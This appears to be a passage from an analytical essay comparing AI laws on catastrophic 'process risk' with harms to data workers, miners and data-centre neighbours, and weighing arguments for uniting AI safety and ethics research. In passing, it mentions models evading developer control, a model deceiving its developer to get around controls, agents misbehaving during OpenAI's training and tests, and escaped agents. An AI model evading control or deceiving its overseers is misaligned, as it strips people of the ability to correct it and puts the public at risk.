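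New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in April 2026. Delaney and colleagues describe its text as substantially identical to California's. They also note a weakness in both laws, which require a company to follow its own plan but set no minimum standard for it. A company could comply by writing a weak plan and following it.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk, in section 22757.11, as a foreseeable and material risk that developing, storing, using or deploying one of these models will materially contribute to either of two results:

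- death or serious injury for more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property

The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
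- evades the control of its developer or user

Because the definition includes development and storage, it covers METR's main worries about unreleased models. Injuries to data workers would almost never meet it. The more than 180 former moderators suing Meta in Kenya exceed the threshold of 50 people, but they describe months of distressing work rather than a single incident, and no model did any of the listed things to them. The landslide at Rubaya killed at least 200 people in one incident, but it wouldn't count because no model caused it. Fumes from a data centre's turbines would be excluded for the same reason. Pollution could qualify if a model hacked a chemical plant and poisoned more than 50 people, but that would be a process risk rather than a cost of production.

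### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Delaney and colleagues note that California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. California defines such incidents narrowly. The theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

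Under SB 53, a company whose weights were stolen might have no duty to report the theft until somebody was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents' behaviour met the definition of deception. The EU's definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49), is broader. It includes serious harm to property and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and it sets no minimum number of victims.

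California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that SB 53 isn't the only legal constraint on testing. The state is seeking civil penalties and an injunction over what agents did during training and tests, so a developer can face legal consequences for a model it hasn't released.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers who are responsible for managing critical safety risks. A developer may not retaliate against these employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The RAISE Act has no comparable section, so employees in New York depend on the state's general whistleblower law.

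These protections would not help a labeller in Nairobi, because she works for a contractor and because low pay and nightmares aren't catastrophic risks. An outsourced red-teamer might not be protected either, even after discovering that a model could help build a weapon.

### What "deploy" means in other AI laws

Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU and found that "deploy" often meant more than releasing or selling a system. The VET AI Act, a bill in the US Senate, would have defined a deployer as an entity that operates a system "for internal use or for use by a third party". Colorado's 2024 AI Act defined deploying as using a high-risk system. These texts suggest that lawmakers do not think only about products on the market.

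Stix and colleagues list 18 texts in support of their findings, but only three were law when the review appeared in April 2025: the EU AI Act and two Colorado statutes. The evidence is therefore weaker than the number of texts suggests. Stix and colleagues also don't recommend stretching existing laws to cover internal use.

A broad definition of "deploy" is useful only if the law gives deployers relevant duties. A Washington state bill would have prohibited deployers from using automated tools that discriminate. Stix and colleagues apply the bill to an AI company that uses its own system internally to assign tasks to engineers. The bill might have protected an engineer who got worse assignments because of her race, but it wouldn't have required the company to stop the same system from copying its own weights.

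SB 53 defines "deploy" narrowly, as making a model available to a third party, but it addresses internal use more than most of the texts in the review do because it mentions internal use separately. Lawmakers who want to cover unreleased models would do better to mention them explicitly than to rely on a broad reading of a word like "deploy".

### Laws on work and pollution

Laws on pay, workplace safety and pollution apply during production, whatever happens to the model. It is often hard to work out which company is responsible and in which country.

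A data worker's employer must follow the labour law of the place where she works. If a contractor employs her, the AI company usually isn't her employer, so she can generally hold it liable only by showing that it controlled her work or broke a duty of its own. Kenyan courts have allowed moderators to sue Meta but haven't decided whether it is liable. The EU's Platform Work Directive makes it easier for people who find tasks through online platforms to claim employee status, but only for work done in the EU.

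Outsourcing has much less effect on process risk. The duties in SB 53 fall on the company that trains the model, and hiring another firm to test the model doesn't remove them.

Environmental law can apply long before a model exists. The US Clean Air Act, which the NAACP invoked against xAI, requires a permit before anyone builds a major new source of air pollution. Under the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, operators of data centres whose computing equipment needs at least 500 kilowatts must report their energy and water use every year. This partly fills a gap in the AI Act, whose reporting rules cover energy but not water, but the figures don't separate AI from a data centre's other work.

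### Laws on minerals and suppliers

EU importers of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold must check whether the metals help finance armed conflict. In the United States, listed companies whose products contain these metals must investigate and disclose whether they came from Congo or its neighbours. Nvidia therefore has to report on the tantalum in its cards, but a company that only buys the cards does not. Neither the EU nor the US rules cover cobalt or lithium.

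The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires companies to look for serious human rights abuses and environmental damage in their own operations and among their suppliers, and to act on what they find. Mines and data-labelling firms could both count as suppliers, so outsourcing work to them would no longer relieve a company of all responsibility.

A revision agreed in 2025 and adopted in 2026 greatly reduced the number of companies the directive covers. The 2024 version applied to EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €450 million. The revision raised those thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. A non-EU company is covered if its turnover in the EU exceeds €1.5 billion, however many people it employs. The duties begin in July 2029.

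Google and Meta easily exceed the threshold for foreign companies. The number of employees is a poor guide to how much hardware and outsourced labour an AI developer gets from its suppliers, because a small staff can use enormous amounts of both. The French developer Mistral has fewer than 5,000 employees, so the directive wouldn't cover it even if its turnover passed €1.5 billion.

The revision also removed an EU-wide rule on when victims could sue for compensation, which leaves the matter to each country. Since 2017, French law has required very large French companies to plan how they will prevent serious abuses by their subsidiaries and regular suppliers, and has allowed victims to sue if a failure to do so causes harm. The law applies to Teleperformance, the moderation company, which is French and large enough, but a worker at Sama, an American company, can't use it against her employer.

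### One gap or two

| Law | Process risk | Extractive harm |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Excludes most research and testing before release; may cover internal use | Requires records of energy use, a copyright policy and a summary of training content |
| Code of Practice | Covers systemic risk throughout a model's life, for signatories | Provides a form for recording energy use |
| SB 53 | Covers catastrophic risk from development, storage and internal use | Nothing |
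| RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53, from January 2027 | Nothing |
| Labour law | Protects people who test models, but not the public | Covers pay and safety, but is hard to enforce against a foreign client |
| Clean Air Act | Nothing | Limits emissions whether or not a company releases a model |
| Conflict-mineral rules | Nothing | Cover four metals, but not companies that only buy finished chips |
| EU due-diligence directive | Little or nothing | Covers abuses by suppliers of very large companies, from July 2029 |

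The table describes two bodies of law that barely overlap, and each has gaps. Timing explains some of the gaps for process risk, such as the exclusion of testing in Article 2(8). Others come from high thresholds and from letting companies set their own standards. Timing explains little about the gaps for extractive harm, which arise because the people who bear the burden often work for a different company, in a different country, from the company that gains most.

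No single reform would therefore close both gaps. If the EU applied the AI Act from the first day of training, it would cover experimental models like OpenAI's prototype, but Sama's labellers would earn no more. If Kenya made foreign clients liable for their contractors' unpaid wages, labellers would be more likely to get paid, but the clients could store their model weights as carelessly as before. The two gaps overlap mainly when a model's output injures a tester. Labour law may entitle her to compensation, but her injury would matter under SB 53 only if it pointed to a much larger disaster.

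## Arguments for and against common ground

Two harms can fall under different laws and still have a lot in common. Someone who wants AI safety and AI ethics researchers to treat them together could appeal to a wider definition of safety, the lack of consent, a shared demand for accountability, or the competition that drives AI development. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the wider definition at length. The other three arguments combine claims that the two groups have mostly made separately.

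### A wider definition of AI safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think a definition of AI safety should explain what the field's standard topics have in common and help people reduce the harm AI causes. They argue that defining the field as research to prevent or reduce harm from developing and using AI systems does both better than the alternatives.

Much standard safety research is on existing models, and its methods work on small harms as well as large ones. A language model writes both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained both. A field that dealt only with future catastrophes would ignore the hate speech, even though it has the same cause.

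To show that their definition would reduce harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. One chooses projects purely by how much harm they are likely to prevent. Another considers only catastrophes from future systems, and the third accepts only engineering methods. Each restriction rules out some useful projects before anyone has judged their merits, so the unrestricted community should prevent more harm. A narrow definition could also let companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

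Some safety researchers may fear that catastrophes would get less attention under the wider definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. They add that the community would still put this work first if it prevents more harm than other work, but they suspect that it doesn't.

A more serious objection to including extractive harm is that harm from making a system may not count as harm from the system. A labeller's nightmares may begin before the model exists, in which case the model can't have caused them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini sometimes write of harms "caused by AI systems", which seems to exclude the labeller. But their formal definition mentions development, and they suggest that safety evaluations could check for environmental damage and harm to data workers during training.

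The first argument for the definition doesn't justify everything the definition includes. Hate speech and bomb instructions belong together because the same filter might remove both from the training data. The collapse of a tantalum mine has no such connection with either, and a better understanding of how models work would not have saved the miners.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini could instead rely on their second argument. Public health includes both vaccination and road safety because both save lives, even though vaccines don't make driving safer. Likewise, a field that aims to prevent as much harm as possible has no reason to ignore harm in a mine. But this makes it hard to say where the field ends. A mining engineer who shores up a tunnel in Congo would be doing AI safety research if she did it because some of the ore goes into AI chips, but not if she did the same work because some of it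 goes into phones.

The definition also leaves out part of what critics of extraction care about. Harding and Kirk-Giannini set aside many questions about power, legitimacy and justice because these aren't mainly about reducing harm. The labeller's nightmares would count as harm, but her low wage might not if the job left her better off, since a wage can be unfair without being harmful. The boundary isn't sharp, because they include research on the private concentration of power and cite Crawford's *Atlas of AI* as an example. They also allow one project to belong to several fields, so a study of data workers' pay could count as ethics research, while a study of their sleep could count as both ethics and safety research.

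Their practical advice doesn't depend on where the boundary lies. They want the same conferences to publish both kinds of work and AI companies to combine their ethics and safety teams. A combined team could more easily notice, for example, that a new round of red-teaming was making the testers ill.

### Risks and burdens that nobody agreed to

The argument from consent has three premises and a conclusion:

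1. Imposing a serious risk or burden on people without their informed consent wrongs them, unless something else justifies it.
2. Companies that develop dangerous models in secret do this to the public.
3. Companies that produce AI do it to many of their suppliers and neighbours.
4. Both practices therefore wrong people in the same way.

METR supplies the second premise when it objects that companies endanger members of the public without their "knowledge or consent". The objection is partly about power. METR thinks society probably doesn't want a few individuals to decide in secret how to use extremely powerful systems, and that people have a right to understand what is happening so they can "give input or prepare". On this point METR comes close to Crawford, who also asks who gets to decide.

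The third premise is most plausible for people who live near a data centre. The NAACP's lawyers allege that xAI installed turbines in Memphis without the necessary permits. If it did, it skipped the step at which a public authority could have refused permission on the neighbours' behalf.

The premise looks weaker for data workers, because they signed contracts. Consent can greatly affect whether an action wrongs someone. A surgeon may cut open a patient who has agreed to an operation, but not one who has refused. Someone who accepts a job labelling violent images seems to have agreed to look at them.

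However, people can consent only to what they know about. The Sama moderator whose contract called him a "customer service representative" had not agreed to the job he got. Consent also counts for less when every alternative is terrible. If a labeller had read an honest description of the job and turned down other decent offers, then under the argument from consent she would have no complaint about the images, though her pay might still be unfair.

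Consent plays a different role for data workers than for people who live near data centres. A data worker can give or refuse consent herself, so the remedies are honest descriptions of the work and better alternatives to it. For residents, officials mostly make the decision. A resident who voted against the project has to live with it anyway, and he can reasonably demand a fair procedure and perhaps compensation, but not a veto.

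A veto for everyone would stop almost any project. Suppose that a data centre needs the agreement of 1,000 residents, and that each is 99% likely to give it, independently of the others:

chance that all 1,000 agree = 0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

That is about 1 in 23,000, and the odds would be no better for a hospital.

Getting consent is even harder when the danger is an unreleased model. Nobody can list the people it might harm, and no single government represents them all. Voters in California have some influence over a company in San Francisco, but a hospital patient in Lyon has none, even though an escaped agent might attack that hospital.

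The argument faces a problem whichever kind of consent it requires. If everyone must consent individually, nearly all industry would count as wrong. If a government's permission is enough, a company that obeys the law has already met the requirement, however dangerous its model may be.

A defender could replace the demand for consent with a weaker one. People exposed to a serious risk or burden should be able to find out about it, and some body that answers to them should have the power to refuse it. Secret development of a dangerous model fails this test, and so does a job description that hides what the job involves.

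### The same demand for accountability

The case for accountability is that companies know far more about production than the people it endangers, and have reasons to keep bad news quiet. Without information, outsiders can't protect themselves, bargain or complain effectively. They therefore need companies to disclose what they are doing, independent experts to check it, and the law to protect insiders who speak out.

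METR asks for all of this. On the ethics side, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, call for compulsory disclosure by developers and stronger independent evaluation. They point out that only developers can say authoritatively where their data came from, who moderated it and what infrastructure they used. Former moderators in Kenya have an interest in being free to speak, since their confidentiality agreements covered facts about their own employment.

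But the two sides mostly want different facts. METR wants to know what models can do, how companies decide whether to build more powerful ones, and how they protect the weights. A data worker wants to know about pay, hours and the material she will have to read. A company could fully answer either set of questions without answering the other. Reuel and colleagues left out reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute because these cover tests for dangers outside their subject, such as biological weapons. That was reasonable for their study, but it shows how little the two kinds of disclosure overlap.

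Some facts would serve both sides, and the best example is the amount of computing used to train a model. California's SB 53 uses this number to decide which developers it covers, because models trained with more computing tend to be more capable. An environmental researcher could use it to estimate electricity use. Suppose that a company trains a model with 10^26 operations, which is the threshold in SB 53, on chips that perform 5 × 10^11 useful operations per joule:

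electricity = 10^26 ÷ (5 × 10^11) = 2 × 10^14 joules ≈ 56 million kilowatt-hours

The chip efficiency here is invented, and the estimate leaves out cooling and failed experiments. To estimate carbon emissions from the electricity used, the researcher would also need to know roughly where the training took place. Even developers may not know this. One told Reuel and colleagues that some computing providers won't reveal a data centre's zip code.

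The two sides could also share some legal protections. A single whistleblower law could protect both an engineer who reports a faulty sandbox and a labeller who reports unpaid overtime. Reuel and colleagues suggest a safe harbour, which would protect companies from legal trouble when they report problems in good faith. This might encourage franker reports about both escaped agents and working conditions. But the safe harbour should protect only the act of reporting. Otherwise, a company could disclose an injury to a data worker and then use the disclosure to defeat her claim.

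Different people would still have to check the reports, because a security expert who can find a flaw in a sandbox has no special ability to tell whether a payslip in Nairobi is accurate.

### Competition as a shared cause

Another argument for common ground is that both kinds of harm come from the race to build more capable models. Companies that fear falling behind have less time for testing and security, which increases process risk. They also build larger models, which need more chips, electricity and data work, and this increases the burden on the people who supply them. If competition causes both kinds of harm, slowing the race should reduce them.

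*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) explains why a company might not slow down by itself. A developer that delays a model to secure its weights falls behind its rivals, while most of the benefit goes to the public. A labelling firm that raises wages when its rivals don't is in much the same position. In each case, every company might prefer that they all behaved better, but none wants to go first.

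Memphis is a good example of haste causing harm during production, because xAI might not have needed its gas turbines if it had waited for the local grid.

Still, two harms can share a cause without being the same kind of harm. A heatwave can cause drownings and ruin crops, but lifeguards can only help prevent the drownings. Competition also isn't necessary for either kind of harm. A company without rivals could store its model weights carelessly, and if it were the only buyer of data work in a city, it could probably pay workers even less than companies do now.

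Someone who believes the two harms share a cause can accept all this and still argue that the cause matters for policy. If governments agreed to limit the size of training runs, they might reduce both harms at once without deciding whether the harms are alike.

Whether a limit on training addresses both concerns depends on what it restricts. Suppose a company plans three training runs of 100 units of computing each. A rule that delays every run by six months gives the company more time for testing, but the company will eventually use the same 300 units. A cap of 80 units per run cuts the total to 240, unless the company adds a fourth run and uses 320. To reduce the burden on suppliers, the rule would have to limit total computing, and it would still not raise the wages of the remaining labellers.

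Saeri and colleagues' survey of AI experts provides weak evidence that the two problems might not shrink together. Experts put the chance of a catastrophe from competition by 2030 at 16.6% if nobody added new safeguards, and at 7% with practical ones. They put the chance of a catastrophe from environmental harm at 12% even with practical safeguards. The evidence is weak because different experts rated the two risks and the survey didn't specify the safeguards.

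### How experts rate environmental harm and dangerous capabilities

Saeri and colleagues' survey is one of the few attempts to measure both kinds of danger on one scale. They surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each of the first two rounds, the experts saw each other's anonymous answers and reasons and could change their own. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or environmental devastation across a continent.

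Without new safeguards, the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Unlike environmental harm, these capabilities were also among the five most severe risks on average. With practical safeguards, the chance of catastrophe was 12% for both dangerous capabilities and environmental harm. The experts apparently thought that society could reduce the danger from a model's abilities quite easily.

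The ratings do not establish that AI experts in general consider the two equally dangerous. Experts rated only risks on which they claimed expertise, so 120 people rated dangerous capabilities and just 34 rated environmental harm. People who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it. With so few respondents, a couple of strong opinions can also shift the average. If two of the 34 had answered 60% instead of zero, the average would have risen by about 3.5 points.

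The survey is a poor guide to extractive harm for other reasons too. Its environmental category includes the electricity that finished models use, and it has no category for data work. The scale puts a landslide that kills 200 miners at the same level as a disaster that kills 900,000 people. Of the 211 experts whose region the study lists, two came from Africa and three from Latin America and the Caribbean, so it included few experts from the places where much of the mining and data work happens.

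The answers on power are better evidence of a shared concern. Saeri and colleagues asked experts of every specialism to name the three risks that worried them most. The concentration of power and unfair distribution of AI's benefits came second, chosen by 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Safety researchers might have been thinking of a coup and ethics researchers of a monopoly, but both would be worried about a few people controlling AI.

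The experts also broadly agreed that, for nearly every risk, users and the affected public are highly vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose models and governments are highly responsible. This supports the argument for accountability, since the people at risk are mostly not the people in control. However, the experts assigned comparatively little responsibility to the companies that supply computing and data. Those companies run data centres and may employ data workers, so accountability for extractive harm would have to include them.

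### What developers disclose about labour and the environment

If developers accepted that safety includes the costs of production, they would presumably report those costs when they release a model. Reuel and colleagues examined 186 release reports for seven kinds of social impact, from bias to the working conditions of data workers and moderators. They scored each report from 0 to 3 on each kind of impact, with 1 for a vague mention and 3 for a detailed account.

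Only 15 of the 186 reports (8.06%) covered data and moderation labour. Anthropic, Meta and Mistral scored zero on labour, and OpenAI averaged 0.24. Independent researchers published much more detailed work than developers on subjects such as bias, but almost nothing on labour, because they can't see a company's contracts.

Developers used to disclose more about the environment. The average score was 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022, 0.5 a year later and 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. Reuel and colleagues date the significant decline from late 2023, though the quarterly averages had already fallen a long way by then. Some of the change may reflect which companies released models in each quarter, since the first average covers only four models. But the earlier reports show that developers can publish this information if they choose to.

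Ten interviews with people at companies and non-profit developers help explain the lack of reporting. One interviewee at a company called the environment "a touchy subject" and thought firms kept quiet to avoid looking bad. Another said that evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business results or satisfy a regulator. Others blamed the lack of good methods. That is a fair excuse for not measuring harms such as the psychological effects of labelling, but a company doesn't need a new method to report what it pays.

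The study measured whether developers reported on a subject, not how they behaved, so a company might treat its data workers well or badly whatever its score. The results also can't show that developers take dangerous capabilities more seriously than labour, since the study didn't score reports on those capabilities.

### How separate the two research communities are

Shared views might also show up in who works with whom. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) studies a network of co-authors. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard irrelevant results, which left 6,442 papers. They found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties were between people in the same camp, and concluded that the divide is "structural".

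The figure leaves out more people than it seems to. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, Roytburg and Miller classed 1,233 as purely safety, 1,003 as purely ethics and 2,328, or 51%, as mixed. They report that 73.5% of safety authors' ties were with other safety authors, and that 68.2% of ethics authors' ties were with other ethics authors. For every 100 ties between the two camps, that implies about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

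safety = 277 ÷ (277 + 100) ≈ 73.5%  
ethics = 214 ÷ (214 + 100) ≈ 68.2%  
overall = (277 + 214) ÷ (277 + 214 + 100) ≈ 83.1%

The overall figure can be reproduced exactly without counting ties to mixed authors, so the calculation seems to have excluded those ties. The figure therefore describes how specialists choose their co-authors, not how everyone in the field does. Specialists do mostly write with others in their own camp. If the 2,236 authors in the two camps had paired up at random, only about 51% of their ties would have stayed within one camp.

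Other results suggest a milder separation. Roytburg and Miller traced chains of co-authors and found that 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% expected by chance. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors were that close, so an ethics author was slightly more likely to be near a random safety author than near another random ethics author.

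They also warn that contact between the camps depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains linking the two camps. The figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the camp labels at random, so most of this dependence comes from the shape of the network rather than the divide.

The search terms also cause problems. The safety list includes ordinary words such as "testing" and "validation", which could make an ethics paper look mixed. The ethics list includes "labor rights" and "environmental justice" but nothing about mining, electricity or data labelling. Roytburg and Miller also left out journals, where scholars of extraction may be more likely to publish. The study is good evidence that specialists in AI safety and AI ethics seldom write papers together, but it provides little evidence about people who study the costs of production.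 Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship doesn't show when researchers read and use each other's work without collaborating.

### The distraction and scoping arguments

Roytburg and Miller trace the divide to two arguments, one from each side. The ethics side's argument, which they call the distraction argument, is that money, talent and attention are limited, and AI is already harming people, many of them from marginalised groups. Each researcher working on a remote chance of extinction is one fewer helping them. If society has to deal with speculative dangers first, the people suffering now may wait forever, which Roytburg and Miller call "deferred justice".

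Some safety advocates think this gets the priorities backwards. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) recall that Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, answered a question about harms such as biometric surveillance by saying that extinction may not be far off, and that other problems will stop mattering if everybody is dead. They reply that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who defines it, and that racism against Black people has been catastrophic for centuries.

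Silva and Oduro also analysed 69,290 papers from ten conferences. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking the share on ethics. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Part of that gap arises because Silva and Oduro's definitions classed research on harm to people and groups, such as discrimination, as ethics. The growth of safety research also doesn't show that it displaced ethics research, because the total number of papers nearly tripled over the period.

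The distraction argument was stronger when process risk was entirely hypothetical. Since the incidents of 2026, part of safety research has dealt with harm that has already happened to organisations. Protecting data workers also needn't compete with safety research for money, because a living wage for labellers would come out of a company's production budget, whereas a charitable foundation might pay for a study of misalignment. Competition for lawmakers' attention is harder to avoid. SB 53, for example, is a detailed law about catastrophic risk that doesn't mention the people who label the data.

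Roytburg and Miller call the complaint about ethics research "the scoping argument". An engineer needs a target she can build towards and test. If a critic tells her to make a model "just" or "inclusive", she may agree completely and still not know what to change. On this view, broad criticism of society protects nobody until someone turns it into instructions.

This objection is reasonable for some research on bias but weak against most demands about production. "Pay every labeller at least this much" and "publish how much water the data centre uses" are easier to test than "give the model good goals". However, the people who could carry out these instructions are mostly purchasing managers and lawmakers, so an engineer might fairly say that the instructions are outside her job.

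Roytburg and Miller believe the two communities need each other and suggest ways to bring them together. They want tests that check whether a model both resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and treats different groups fairly. They also want joint conference sessions, and they think methods for examining a model's internal workings could help auditors look for bias. These ideas could unite researchers who study what models do. They offer less to those who study how companies make models, because a model could pass every such test even if the people who labelled its data couldn't support their families.
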